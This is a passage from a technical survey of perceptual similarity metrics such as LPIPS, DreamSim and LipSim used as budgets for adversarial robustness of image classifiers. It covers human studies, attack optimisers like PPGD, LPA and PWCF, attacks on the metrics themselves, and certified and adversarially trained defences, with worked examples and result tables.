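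DreamSim matches human judgments better than R-LPIPS by almost 25 percentage points on NIGHTS, but by only 0.3 on BAPPS. Each had an advantage on the collection it was trained on, NIGHTS for DreamSim and BAPPS for R-LPIPS. Still, DreamSim is much better at measuring whether two scenes resemble each other and hardly better at measuring distortions of the same photograph, which are more like adversarial perturbations.

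All five distances score between 68% and 75% on BAPPS, and disagreement among people may partly explain why none scores higher. If three people in five prefer one patch, no distance can match more than 60% of their choices.

Adversarial training improved CLIP's agreement with people on both collections, although it usually lowers a model's accuracy on clean images. Croce and colleagues suggest that it makes the network rely less on fine detail that means nothing to people and more on features such as shape. Adversarial training also makes the distance harder to attack, whereas ordinary CLIP, DINO and DreamSim almost always choose wrongly once an attacker perturbs the reference image.

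Even perfect agreement on this task would not show where to set a budget, because the task tests only which of two distances is smaller, not the distance at which a change becomes visible. For example, squaring every LPIPS score would change the budget without changing any of the choices.

NIGHTS also measures a different kind of similarity. People can judge two images of different dogs in the same pose to be the closest pair available, although nobody would mistake one for the other. A distance that fits these judgments may therefore be too tolerant to keep a change invisible, but better at preserving the overall content.

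### Changing what the picture shows

Sharif and colleagues asked people what they saw in an image, rather than whether they saw a change. They recruited 399 participants in the United States through Prolific, an online research platform, and ran a separate study for each of three norms. Each participant saw only one type of image: unaltered images, images perturbed to fool a classifier, or images perturbed to fool both a classifier and people. No participant saw an image together with its original. For each of 25 images, participants chose one of ten labels and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

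The L0 study used 28×28 images of handwritten digits. An existing attack produced the images meant to fool only the classifier, and changed 4.9% of the pixels on average. To make the images meant to fool people, a member of the research team edited digits by hand in a photo editor, watching the classifier's output and changing as few pixels as possible. These edits changed 4.5% of the pixels, or about 35 out of 784.

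The L2 and L-infinity studies used CIFAR-10 photographs. An algorithm made two sets of perturbed images at the same norm. It aimed for high SSIM in the set meant to fool only the classifier and low SSIM in the set meant to fool people too.

The last three columns show how often participants chose the correct label.

| Norm | Size of the change | Unaltered | Made to fool the classifier | Made to fool people too |
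|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 4.9% or 4.5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

Random guessing among ten labels would give 10%, so 3% means that changing 35 pixels made people systematically read a different digit. They were also confident in their answers, with an average rating of 4.19 for the edited digits and 4.47 for the unaltered ones.

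For the photographs, however, confidence fell from 4.31 to 2.97 in the L2 study and from 4.45 to 3.04 in the L-infinity study. Many of these images had probably become hard to recognise without looking convincingly like another object.

The photograph studies also give evidence for SSIM. At the same L2 distance, people labelled 89% of the high-SSIM images correctly and 57% of the low-SSIM ones. At the same L-infinity distance, the figures were 79% and 36%. So SSIM can detect damage that a norm misses, even though L2's ordering of the images agreed slightly better with the ratings that Fezza and colleagues collected.

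These results show that an image's content can change while the image stays within a norm budget, but the budgets for photographs were large. An L-infinity distance of 0.1 is about 25/255, more than three times the common budget of 8/255. An L2 distance of 6 is six times the CIFAR-10 budget that Laidlaw and colleagues used. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that fooling people may be impossible at lower limits.

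### Invariance-based adversarial examples

If a perturbation within the budget changes what an image shows, a model that keeps the original label is counted as robust, even though anyone looking at the image would call that label wrong. Researchers call such an image an invariance-based adversarial example because the model's answer stays the same when it should change.

In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) studied an extreme form of this failure. He reversed the usual attack by setting a minimum L2 distance instead of a maximum and searching for images that the classifier still labels correctly. On CIFAR-10, the classifier kept the original label with almost complete confidence at every distance tested. Five people also labelled these images, with the option to answer "cannot tell", as well as photographs with random noise of the same L2 norm.

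| L2 distance | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier correct | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| People correct, attack images | 85% | 88% | 88% | 63% | 37% | 9% | 8% |
| People correct, random noise | 85% | 73% | 81% | 50% | 44% | 8% | 5% |

At the two largest distances, people chose "cannot tell" for about 80% of the attack images, which had turned into coloured noise. By contrast, people confidently read the edited digits as something else. In both cases, the original label no longer describes what people see.

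This small pilot collected between 12 and 23 answers for each distance above zero in the attack row, too few to establish whether the attack images are easier to read than images with random noise. Its results fit those of Sharif and colleagues, whose participants were correct between 57% and 89% of the time at an L2 distance of 6, depending on the perturbation. In both studies, people began to have trouble with 32×32 photographs at L2 distances of roughly 5 to 8.

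At distances of 1 and 2.5, which are closer to common budgets, people did no worse than on clean images. This is only mildly reassuring, because Borji designed the perturbations to keep the classifier's answer, and perturbations designed to mislead people might reduce their performance more at the same distance.

Ordinary adversarial training did not help. A classifier trained this way had 45% robust accuracy against a standard attack, but it still assigned every image its original label at the largest distance. Adversarial training rewards a model for keeping the same label under small changes, but does not train it to change the label when the content disappears.

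Borji also tried other neural networks as substitutes for human viewers. At the largest distance, a different CIFAR-10 classifier still recognised 48.5% of the images and CLIP recognised 24%, compared with 8% for people. Networks can evidently detect traces of the original that people cannot. LPIPS also relies on a neural network, so it could give a small distance when those traces survive, even if people no longer recognise the image. Laidlaw and colleagues asked people whether images within an LPIPS budget looked the same as the originals, but did not ask them to label the images, so their study doesn't directly measure how often the content changes within such a budget.

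## How is an attack kept inside each kind of budget?

Most attacks change an image in many small steps. Each step moves the image in a direction that should raise the classifier's loss quickly, and if the result exceeds the budget, the attack brings it back within the limit. For the common norm budgets, one-line formulas give both the direction and the correction. LPIPS has no such formulas, so attacks under an LPIPS budget have to approximate both, and a poor approximation can make a model look more robust than it is.

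### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard attack for norm budgets. It alternates between a step that raises the loss and a projection, which moves an image that breaks the budget to the nearest image that respects it. (Strictly, the attack ascends, but the name has stuck.)

The step uses the gradient of the loss, *g*, which lists how fast the loss rises as each colour value rises. If the loss were exactly linear, the best steps of size η would be

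$$\text{L-infinity:}\;\; \eta\,\text{sign}(g) \qquad\qquad \text{L2:}\;\; \eta\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}$$

L-infinity limits the change to each value separately, so every value moves by the full step size η in whichever direction raises the loss. L2 limits the combined size of the changes, and the step changes values more where the gradient is larger. For a gradient of (3, −4) and η = 1, the L-infinity step is (1, −1) and the L2 step is (0.6, −0.8).

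The projections are just as short. If δ is the total perturbation so far, they replace it with

$$\text{L-infinity:}\;\; \min(\max(\delta_i, -\varepsilon), \varepsilon) \text{ for each } i \qquad\qquad \text{L2:}\;\; \delta \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{\varepsilon}{\|\delta\|_2}\right)$$

An L-infinity budget of 8/255 limits the change to each pixel value to 8 levels, so a change of 11 is cut to 8 and a change of 5 stays at 5. The L2 projection shrinks the whole perturbation by a single factor, so its direction stays the same.

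Colour values must also stay between 0 and 1. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* that under L-infinity an attack can apply this limit and the budget one after the other, in either order, and still reach the nearest permitted image. This fails under L2. For example, if a two-value image is (0.9, 0.2), the L2 budget is 0.5, and the attack proposes a change of (0.6, 0.8), the first value can rise by only 0.1.

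| Method | Resulting change | Distance from the proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| Shrink to the budget, then clip to the colour range | (0.1, 0.4) | 0.640 |
| Clip to the colour range, then shrink to the budget | (0.062, 0.496) | 0.618 |
| Exact projection | (0.1, 0.490) | 0.588 |

Both shortcuts give a permitted image, though not the nearest one. AutoAttack, a widely used package of attacks, clips first, and Liang and colleagues found that this gives a much better approximation than the other shortcut.

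### Perceptual PGD

*Optimization for Robustness Evaluation beyond ℓp Metrics* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2022) points out that ordinary PGD works only where the projection has a formula. The LPIPS projection has none, because the permitted region isn't convex and finding its edge requires running the backbone. The best step has no simple formula either, because it depends on *J*, the Jacobian that defines the LPIPS ellipsoid, and *J* differs from image to image.

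Laidlaw and colleagues approximate both operations in Perceptual Projected Gradient Descent (PPGD). They first treat the loss and the activations as linear near the current image. A small step δ then raises the loss by about *g*ᵀδ and covers an LPIPS distance of about ‖*J*δ‖₂. The best step of size η solves

$$\max_\delta \; g^\top \delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|J\delta\|_2 \le \eta$$

At the solution, the gradient of the loss and the gradient of the constraint must point the same way, which gives *J*ᵀ*J*δ = μ*g* for some positive number μ. Solving for δ and scaling it to the right size gives

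$$\delta^* = \eta \, \frac{(J^\top J)^{-1} g}{\|J (J^\top J)^{-1} g\|_2}$$

In the two-value image whose Jacobian is diag(10, 1), LPIPS is ten times as sensitive to the first value as to the second. Suppose the loss gradient is (1, 1) and the step size is 1. *J*ᵀ*J* is diag(100, 1), and multiplying the gradient by its inverse gives (0.01, 1). Multiplying that by *J* gives (0.1, 1), which has length 1.005. Dividing (0.01, 1) by this length gives the best step, about (0.01, 0.995).

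The L2 step of size 1 is (0.707, 0.707), because both values raise the loss equally fast. This step has an LPIPS distance of about 7.1. Shrinking it to an LPIPS distance of 1 leaves (0.0995, 0.0995), which raises the loss by 0.2, while the PPGD step raises it by 1.005. PPGD raises the loss about five times as much at the same LPIPS distance because it puts nearly all the change in the value that affects LPIPS much less.

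The formula is impractical to use directly because *J*ᵀ*J* has about 23 billion entries for a 224×224 colour image. PPGD therefore uses the conjugate gradient method, which solves the equation using only products of *J*ᵀ*J* with vectors. To find *Jv*, PPGD moves the image very slightly in direction *v*, runs the backbone again and measures the change in the activations. It then multiplies the result by *J*ᵀ using backpropagation, the usual way to compute gradients in a neural network.

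If the method starts from zero, its first iteration gives a step along *g*, the same direction as the L2 step. Later iterations turn the step towards changes that add little LPIPS distance. Two iterations solve the two-value example exactly. Laidlaw and colleagues stop after five, even on images with 150,528 values, so their step is probably not very close to the best one.

### Two approximate projections

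When a PPGD step takes the image over the budget, an approximate projection brings it back. Laidlaw and colleagues tried two methods. Bisection moves the image straight back towards the clean one, halving the search interval ten times to find where to stop. Newton's method moves the image in the direction that reduces the LPIPS distance fastest, usually for two or three steps. Its target is set slightly inside the budget so that the method finishes.

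Bisection and Newton's method can give very different results. With the same Jacobian and a budget of 1, a perturbation of (0.2, 0.8) has an LPIPS distance of about 2.15. Bisection shrinks both parts equally, to (0.093, 0.371). Newton's method gives about (0.060, 0.793), because it removes most of the change to the sensitive value and leaves the other almost the same. It moves the image by 0.14, compared with 0.44 for bisection, and keeps nearly twice as much of the gain in loss.

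PPGD with bisection takes more computation than ordinary PGD. By Laidlaw and colleagues' count, 40 steps need 800 forward and 800 backward passes when the classifier and backbone are separate networks. 200 steps of ordinary PGD need 200 of each.

### The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack

Laidlaw and colleagues' second method, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA), lets the image leave the budget during the search and subtracts a penalty from the loss:

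$$\max_{x'} \; L(f(x'), y) - \lambda \max(0,\; d(x, x') - \varepsilon)$$

The penalty is zero while the distance is within the budget, and beyond that it equals the excess multiplied by a weight λ. For example, if the budget is 0.5 and the distance is 0.7, the penalty is 0.002 when λ is 0.01 and 20 when λ is 100.

A penalty alone is a soft bound. It worsens the attack's objective when the image exceeds the limit but doesn't prevent it from doing so. LPA starts with a penalty weight of 0.01 and runs five rounds of gradient steps. Between rounds, it multiplies the weight by ten if the image is outside the budget, so the weight can reach 100. If the image is still outside after the last round, LPA projects it back into the budget. This gives LPA a hard bound, which the output never exceeds.

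LPA's steps are simpler than PPGD's. Each step follows the gradient of the penalised loss, without the correction by *J*ᵀ*J*, and LPA adjusts only its length so that it covers a chosen LPIPS distance. That distance starts at the whole budget and shrinks to a tenth of it.

Adversarial training has to generate new perturbations for every batch of images, so Laidlaw and colleagues also made a faster version, Fast-LPA. It runs a single round, during which it raises the weight from 1 to 10, and skips the final projection. Its images can therefore exceed the budget, and Laidlaw and colleagues use it only for training, not to measure robustness. Exceeding the budget also affects training. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, training without projection at a budget of 0.4 gave results similar to training with projection at 0.5.

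*Demiguise Attack* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2021) uses a penalty instead of a budget. Its main version minimises a weighted LPIPS distance plus a term that falls to zero once the attack succeeds. It fooled the classifier every time in one comparison, but because the distance had no limit, that success rate doesn't show how robust the model is. Assessing robustness would require measuring the LPIPS distances afterwards and discarding the images that exceeded a chosen limit.

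### Self-bounded and externally bounded attacks

Every LPIPS attack targets a classifier and measures distance with a backbone network. A self-bounded attack uses the classifier itself as the backbone, while an externally bounded attack uses a separate network, such as AlexNet.

A self-bounded attack measures the size of a change using the activations of the classifier it attacks, so what counts as a small change differs between classifiers. If a classifier's activations respond strongly to slight changes, its attacker can change the image less, and the classifier may score well for that reason alone. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore use AlexNet to measure changes in their main evaluations, which applies the same measure to every classifier.

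They also tested eight attacks on one ResNet-50 classifier trained against perceptual attacks. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on ImageNet-100 under each attack, so lower accuracy means a stronger attack. The budgets differ because distances measured with AlexNet are larger.

| Attack and projection | Self-bounded, budget 0.25 | Bounded with AlexNet, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| PPGD, bisection | 43.3% | 45.2% |
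| PPGD, Newton's method | 49.7% | 28.7% |
| LPA, bisection | 39.6% | 4.2% |
| LPA, Newton's method | 53.8% | 2.4% |

The permitted images differ between the two columns, so part of the gap between them may come from the budgets rather than the attacks. Within a column, the permitted images are the same and only the search differs. In the AlexNet column, measured accuracy ranges from 45.2% down to 2.4%. The lowest figure is the most informative because it is based on permitted images that fool the classifier, which the weaker searches behind the higher figures failed to find.

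Newton's method does better than bisection with AlexNet but worse in the self-bounded attacks, so neither projection is better for every test. The self-bounded column may overstate the classifier's robustness, since its lowest figure, 39.6%, is only the best result from four searches.

### Success within an LPIPS budget of 0.5

Liang and colleagues built a different kind of attack, PWCF (PyGRANSO With Constraint-Folding), to check such results. It adapts PyGRANSO, a general-purpose program for optimisation with constraints. PWCF needs only a loss and a distance that have gradients almost everywhere, not a projection formula. At each step, it balances raising the loss against reducing any violation of the constraints.

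Two changes let the program handle images. The first, constraint folding, combines many limits into one. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values that must each stay between 0 and 1. PWCF takes the amount by which each value breaks its limit and requires the L2 norm of all those amounts to be zero. If only two values exceed their limits, by 0.03 and 0.04, the folded violation is 0.05.

The second change is that PWCF caps the margin loss at 0.01. This loss is the classifier's highest score for a wrong label minus its score for the right one, so any positive value means the image is misclassified. Raising the loss past the cap has no benefit, so the optimization can then focus on bringing the image within the budget. PWCF also checks whether it has nearly stopped improving, while ordinary PGD runs for a fixed number of steps.

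Liang and colleagues compared four methods on the 5,000 validation images of ImageNet-100, with an LPIPS budget of 0.5 and a classifier trained against perceptual attacks. They ran each method with the margin loss and with cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which grows without limit as the classifier's probability for the right label approaches zero. An attack counts as successful only if the image fools the classifier and stays within the budget.

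| Method | Success, margin loss | Over budget, margin loss | Success, cross-entropy | Over budget, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-LPA | 56.8% | 41.6% | 3.5% | 73.8% |
| PPGD | 38.5% | 0% | 25.5% | 5.4% |
| LPA | 97.0% | 0% | 80.5% | 0% |
| PWCF | 100% | 0% | 93.6% | 0.6% |

Fast-LPA can't measure robustness because its images often exceed the budget. With cross-entropy, nearly three-quarters of them did. An evaluator who didn't check the distances would wrongly count over-budget images as successes, while one who discarded them would find that almost no attacks succeeded.

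PPGD with the margin loss, by contrast, kept all its images within the budget, but most of them failed to fool the classifier. PWCF found an image within the budget that fooled the classifier for every photograph, so the classifier's robustness doesn't explain PPGD's failures. In a separate test on 85 images, PWCF searched for the smallest LPIPS distance needed to fool the same classifier, and every distance it found was far below 0.5.

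PWCF's perfect score may include some images that lie slightly over the budget. Liang and colleagues generally let the program stop once the total violation is below 0.01, and they may have used the same tolerance when counting violations. This is unlikely to change the result much, because the smallest fooling distances are so far below 0.5.

Laidlaw and colleagues had already tested this classifier at the same budget. Their LPA attack made it misclassify 98.4% of the images, close to the 97.0% in the table. Their PPGD attack made it misclassify 68.9%, compared with 38.5% in the table. So the same attack can give results about 30 percentage points apart, perhaps because of different settings, such as the number of steps or the type of projection.

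A perceptual robustness score depends partly on the optimiser. Against the same classifier, with the same loss and budget, PPGD succeeds 38.5% of the time and PWCF succeeds 100% of the time. Testing with PPGD alone would make the model look moderately robust, when PWCF shows that it has no robustness at that distance.

Norm budgets have this weakness too, but usually to a smaller degree. On a CIFAR-10 classifier with an L2 budget of 0.5, AutoAttack's version of PGD and PWCF gave robust accuracies between 81.0% and 82.0% with either loss. Combining all their successful images lowered the figure only to 80.8%. PWCF isn't always reliable, though. On another classifier with an L-infinity budget of 0.03, it gave a robust accuracy of 88.7% with cross-entropy and 68.2% with the margin loss.

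Liang and colleagues conclude that 0.5 is too large to be a reasonable budget, but their evidence shows only that it is uninformative for this classifier, since a good attack always succeeds. A budget is supposed to describe which changes matter to people, and the ease of fooling one classifier doesn't settle that. Liang and colleagues recommend reporting the smallest fooling distance for each image instead, which would still separate two models that both score zero at 0.5.

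In *Implications of Solution Patterns on Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Liang and colleagues found that LPA and PWCF also differ in how widely they spread their changes under the same perceptual distance. A model might resist one pattern but not the other, so they argue for combining several attacks in a test.

### Capping each change under an L1 budget

Even with a norm, the way an attack enforces its limit can decide the outcome. An L1 budget leaves an attack free to spend the whole total on a few values. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) kept the L1 budget and added a cap on the change to any single colour value. The two limits together do have an exact projection. For a proposed perturbation *v*, it is

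$$z_i = \text{clip}\big(\text{sign}(v_i)\max(|v_i| - \tau, 0),\; l_i,\; u_i\big)$$

The limits *l* and *u* combine the cap with the colour range. The projection shrinks every change by the same amount τ, sets any change smaller than τ to zero, and clips the rest to the cap. A short search finds the value of τ that makes the total fit the budget.

Suppose the proposed changes are 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, with an L1 budget of 0.5 and a cap of 0.25.

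| Method | Resulting changes | Total |
|---|---|---|
| L1 projection, no cap | 0.5, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 |
| L1 projection, then clip to the cap | 0.25, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| Joint projection | 0.25, 0.175, 0.075, 0 | 0.5 |

Clipping afterwards leaves half the budget unused. The joint projection moves that half to other values, and an attack that applies this projection at every step can also adapt its search to the cap.

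Shirian and colleagues tested the difference on 4,750 CIFAR-10 images that an ordinary classifier labelled correctly. The L1 budget was 4, which without a cap would be enough to change four colour values from minimum to maximum. Each value's change was capped at 16/255, so an attack had to change at least 64 values to use the whole budget. APGD-L1 is AutoAttack's version of PGD for L1, and FMN-L1 searches for the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier.

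| Attack | Success without a cap | Clipped to the cap afterwards | Capped during the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-L1 | 96% | 47% | 92% |
| FMN-L1 | 96% | 4% | 92% |

In both capped columns, the final images satisfy the same limits. The cap lowers FMN-L1's success rate by about four percentage points, but an evaluator who clipped the finished images would conclude that it nearly defeats the attack. Clipping probably weakens FMN-L1 the most because its perturbations are only just large enough to work, so removing almost any part of them restores the correct label.

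The pattern held across 18 combinations of attack and ordinary classifier. In each one, the tightest tested cap that kept at least 95% of the uncapped success rate was 32/255 or lower. At those caps, the median attack kept 97% of its success while its largest single change fell by 80%. Results varied more for adversarially trained models. On two models trained against L-infinity attacks, APGD-L1 kept less than 95% of its uncapped success rate under every cap tested.

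Some attacks did better with a cap than without one. Against the ImageNet classifier ViT-B/16, APGD-L1 succeeded on 63.5% of images with no cap and 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. The uncapped search must have missed perturbations that would have worked, because every image the cap allows is also allowed without it. More searching narrowed a similar gap on ResNet-50, where the capped attack led by 4 percentage points after one run and by 2 after five.

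The cap also lowered LPIPS. The next table compares each attack with and without its chosen cap on ImageNet photographs, with an L1 budget of 20 and a ResNet-50 classifier. SLIDE is another L1 attack.

| Attack | Cap | Success, uncapped and capped | Median LPIPS, uncapped and capped | Fall in LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-L1 | 4/255 | 89.4%, 85.5% | 0.0155, 0.0049 | 68% |
| FMN-L1 | 8/255 | 90.1%, 88.6% | 0.0041, 0.0025 | 38% |
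| SLIDE | 8/255 | 86.6%, 83.7% | 0.0098, 0.0073 | 26% |

LPIPS also fell when Shirian and colleagues considered only photographs on which both versions of an attack had succeeded. Both versions of each attack had the same L1 budget but may not have used the same amount of it, so a smaller total change could explain part of the fall.

In a separate test, they gave the uncapped APGD-L1 attack the same L1 total on each image as the capped attack had used. The capped perturbations were still far more spread out, with a median largest change of 4 levels, compared with about 117 for the uncapped attack. Judging by the measured spread, their L2 norm was roughly 65% smaller at the same L1 total. Such a drop could well lower the LPIPS distance too, but they didn't report LPIPS for these matched pairs. They also didn't ask people to look at the images, and they caution that a lower LPIPS distance doesn't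 prove that a perturbation is invisible.

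## Can a perceptual metric itself be fooled?

A perceptual budget based on LPIPS relies on a neural network, the same kind of model whose vulnerability to adversarial perturbations it is meant to measure. Anyone who can compute the metric's gradient can attack it much as they would attack a classifier, by searching for a small change to the pixels that produces a wrong distance.

### Overstated and understated distances

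A metric overstates a distance when it gives a large value to an invisible change, and understates it when it gives a small value to an obvious one.

When LPIPS overstates the distance between an image and its perturbed copy, an invisible perturbation can fall outside the budget. The defender then doesn't prepare the model for it, as happens with a norm budget that is too narrow. An evaluator who limits attacks to the same budget also misses it, and so reports a robust accuracy that is too high.

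When a perceptual metric understates how much an image has changed, some visibly altered images fall within the distance limit. An attacker who relies on a low LPIPS score to keep a change hidden may therefore produce a visible one. An evaluator who counts these images as successful attacks reports a robust accuracy that is too low, and a defender who trains on them may teach the model to keep labels that no longer fit.

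A perceptual metric can understate distortion even when nobody is trying to fool it. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that JPEG compression had low LPIPS distances despite leaving significant artefacts. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, reports an average LPIPS distance of 0.09 for perturbations of 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.40 for 32/255. It treats a low score only as evidence of low measured distortion, and doesn't call any of the perturbations imperceptible.

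### Both errors in LPIPS

*E-LPIPS* (2019) deliberately produced both errors, using 30 photographs. To get an understated distance, it measured the LPIPS distance between a photograph and a slightly noisy copy, then searched within that distance of the photograph for the image closest to a completely different picture. The results looked very different from the original photographs and were about 16 times as far from them in L2 as the noisy copies were.

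To make LPIPS overstate the distance between images, the researchers maximized it while keeping the L2 change small. With a VGG backbone, the perturbed images were 3.1 times as far from their originals as different photographs in the set were from each other on average. The researchers judged by eye that the changes were hard to see.

Both attacks work because the LPIPS ellipsoids are so stretched. On 64×64 images, the ratio between the metric's highest and lowest sensitivity averaged about 112 million. This ratio is for squared distance, so the longest axis is roughly 10,000 times as long as the shortest. An attacker can exploit any direction in which the metric differs from human perception.

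The E-LPIPS metric averages LPIPS over random shifts, flips, colour changes and rescalings of both images, with some changes to the network. This cut the ratio to about 26,000 and the distance in the understatement attack from 16-fold to 3-fold. Its agreement with human choices was still 69.2%, which is between the scores of the VGG and SqueezeNet versions of LPIPS.

### Reversed judgements

In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) tested whether invisible changes could reverse a metric's ranking of two images. They took 12,227 comparisons from BAPPS in which all the human raters had judged the same distorted patch closer to the reference, and perturbed that patch until the metric rated the other one closer. Their PGD attack changed each colour value by less than 4 on a 0–255 scale. A separate attack changed a single pixel and needed only the metric's output.

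The last two columns count only the comparisons that the metric had originally judged correctly.

| Metric | Correct before the attack | Reversed by PGD | Reversed by one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 79.7% | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 80.8% | 54% | 18% |
| LPIPS, AlexNet | 92.4% | 78% | 82% |
| LPIPS, VGG | 89.8% | 88% | 66% |
| DISTS | 91.3% | 21% | 67% |

The L2 row is a useful baseline because an L2 distance can never change by more than the L2 norm of the perturbation, so the attack can reverse only comparisons that were already close. PGD reversed far more of LPIPS's correct choices, although LPIPS had agreed with people more often before the attack. On 256×256 images from another collection, where people had a clear preference, PGD reversed 73% of the choices for LPIPS with AlexNet and only 6% for L2. Ghildyal and Liu judged the changes invisible based on low pixel error and their own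 inspection rather than a viewer study.

They also ran the attack in the other direction, perturbing the patch that people considered less similar to the reference. LPIPS with AlexNet then scored that patch as more similar in 60% of the comparisons it had originally gotten right, so a small perturbation can also hide from the metric a distortion that people see.

The attacks transferred to other metrics to a limited degree. Ghildyal and Liu attacked LPIPS with AlexNet by moving pixels slightly and then adding 20 steps of PGD. The perturbed images reversed 12% of correct choices for L2, 33% each for DISTS and E-LPIPS, and 43% for LPIPS with VGG. Moving pixels alone reversed 21% for E-LPIPS and 6% for LPIPS with VGG, so E-LPIPS's random transformations didn't protect it against this attack. Transfer was much weaker on the 256×256 images, where 20 steps of PGD alone reversed 11% of correct choices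 for LPIPS with VGG and at most 7% for any other metric tested.

DreamSim is no harder to fool. In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) perturbed the reference image in each comparison. DreamSim's agreement with human judgments fell from 96.2% to 46.3% at an L2 norm of 0.5, and to 0.9% at a norm of 2. Spread evenly over a 224×224 colour image, a norm of 0.5 changes each colour value by about a third of one level on the 0–255 scale.

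### Adversarial training for metrics

R-LPIPS uses adversarial training to make LPIPS harder to fool. During training, Ghazanfari and colleagues perturb one of the two distorted patches to make the metric's prediction of the human choice as wrong as possible, then adjust the metric to reduce that error. According to their formula, training changes only the channel weights and a small network that turns distances into predicted choices. The backbone stays fixed, although they describe the result as using adversarially trained features.

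R-LPIPS is modestly more robust than LPIPS. Averaged over the six groups of distortions in BAPPS, an L-infinity attack of 8/255 on one patch lowered agreement with human judgments from 69.8% to 59.9% for LPIPS and from 69.2% to 62.4% for R-LPIPS. Croce and colleagues later attacked the reference patch, which affects both distances at once. Their 100-step attack, with half the budget, reduced R-LPIPS's agreement to 7.0%.

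Ghazanfari and colleagues also report that L-infinity changes of 0.05 pushed nearly all ImageNet-100 photographs past an LPIPS distance of 0.5, while their R-LPIPS distances stayed small. This is weaker evidence for R-LPIPS's robustness than it seems. A change of 0.05 is about 13/255, and viewers in Laidlaw and colleagues' study noticed 39% of perturbations at 8/255, so many of these changes may have been visible. R-LPIPS also has different weights, and reducing every weight would shrink all its distances without making it more robust. This difference in scale also affects the interpretation of their attacks on classifiers, which reduced two perceptually trained models to at most 0.2% accuracy within an R-LPIPS budget of 0.5. That budget may allow larger changes than an LPIPS budget of 0.5.

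In this kind of training, a perturbation can slightly lower an image's quality, so the rating people gave the unperturbed image is no longer quite right. *BiRQA* (Gushchin, Vatolin and Antsiferova, 2026) addresses this problem by leaving half the images in each training batch unperturbed, as anchors. It penalises the metric when a perturbed image's score falls outside the range between the scores of two anchors, the ones whose human ratings are closest to that image's own.

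They tested it on KADID-10k, a collection of distorted photographs with human ratings. The table gives rank correlations with those ratings before and after AutoAttack with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. BiRQA, their own metric, combines hand-designed image features with a small network.

| Metric | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 0.893 | 0.239 |
| LPIPS, ordinary adversarial training | 0.858 | 0.266 |
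| LPIPS, anchored training | 0.860 | 0.532 |
| BiRQA, anchored training | 0.941 | 0.597 |

Ordinary adversarial training again helps LPIPS very little. Anchored training doubles its score under attack, but even BiRQA loses more than a third of its correlation. Gushchin and colleagues prove a limit on the metric's rating error that depends on how well the metric scores the anchors and ranks the perturbed images. The proof covers only the perturbed images in a training batch, so it guarantees nothing against perturbations that the training attack failed to find.

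### LipSim and the Lipschitz bound

A metric can offer a guarantee if its network limits how much any change in the input can alter the output. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) defines a function as K-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than K times the change in its input, with both measured here in L2. LipSim uses a network with K = 1. Ghazanfari and colleagues trained it to imitate DreamSim's embeddings, the lists of numbers DreamSim computes for each image, and then tuned it on the human choices in NIGHTS.

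LipSim scales each embedding *f*(*x*) to length one. Its distance is one minus the cosine similarity, which for vectors of length one is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Suppose that

- the reference image *x* has the embedding (1, 0)
- image A has (0.8, 0.6)
- image B has (0.6, −0.8)

The reference is then at a distance of 0.2 from A and 0.4 from B, so LipSim chooses A by a margin of 0.2. That margin equals *f*(*x*) · (*f*(A) − *f*(B)). A perturbation δ of the reference moves *f*(*x*) by at most ‖δ‖₂, so it changes the margin by at most ‖δ‖₂ times the distance between the embeddings of A and B. The choice cannot change while ‖δ‖₂ is below

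$$r = \frac{d(x, B) - d(x, A)}{\|f(A) - f(B)\|_2} = \frac{0.4 - 0.2}{1.414} \approx 0.141$$

This is a certificate, a proof that covers every perturbation up to that size, including ones no attack has found. If B had the embedding (0.6, 0.8) instead, neither distance would change, but the certified radius would be 0.707. The embeddings of A and B would be closer together, so moving the reference would change the two distances by more similar amounts.

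A radius of 0.141, about 36/255, allows a change of 36 levels to one colour value, or less than a tenth of a level to every value in a 224×224 image. The next table shows how often one version of LipSim both agreed with people on NIGHTS and had a certificate at least as large as the given radius.

| L2 radius | Certified agreement |
|---|---|
| 0 (clean images) | 85.6% |
| 36/255 | 62.9% |
| 72/255 | 35.4% |
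| 108/255 | 11.2% |

Training with a larger margin raised the last figure to 23.5% but lowered clean agreement to 82.9%. The certificates are conservative, since an actual attack at an L2 norm of 0.5, larger than 108/255, left agreement at 82.9%, compared with 46.3% for DreamSim.

LipSim is less robust under L-infinity. With a limit of 0.03, ordinary PGD left it at 75.3% agreement, but AutoAttack's version of PGD reduced it to 15.2%, so the choice of optimiser matters here as it does for classifiers.

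### Metrics from robust CLIP models

Croce and colleagues adversarially trained the image encoder itself, using L-infinity perturbations of 4/255 on ImageNet. One of their two methods trains CLIP to match perturbed images with the names of their categories. The other keeps each perturbed image's embedding close to the original CLIP model's embedding of the clean image.

The table compares the result of the first method with other metrics under the same attacks on the reference image. LipSim is the version trained with the larger margin.

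| Metric | NIGHTS, clean | NIGHTS, L-infinity 4/255 | NIGHTS, L2 of 3 | BAPPS, clean | BAPPS, L-infinity 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
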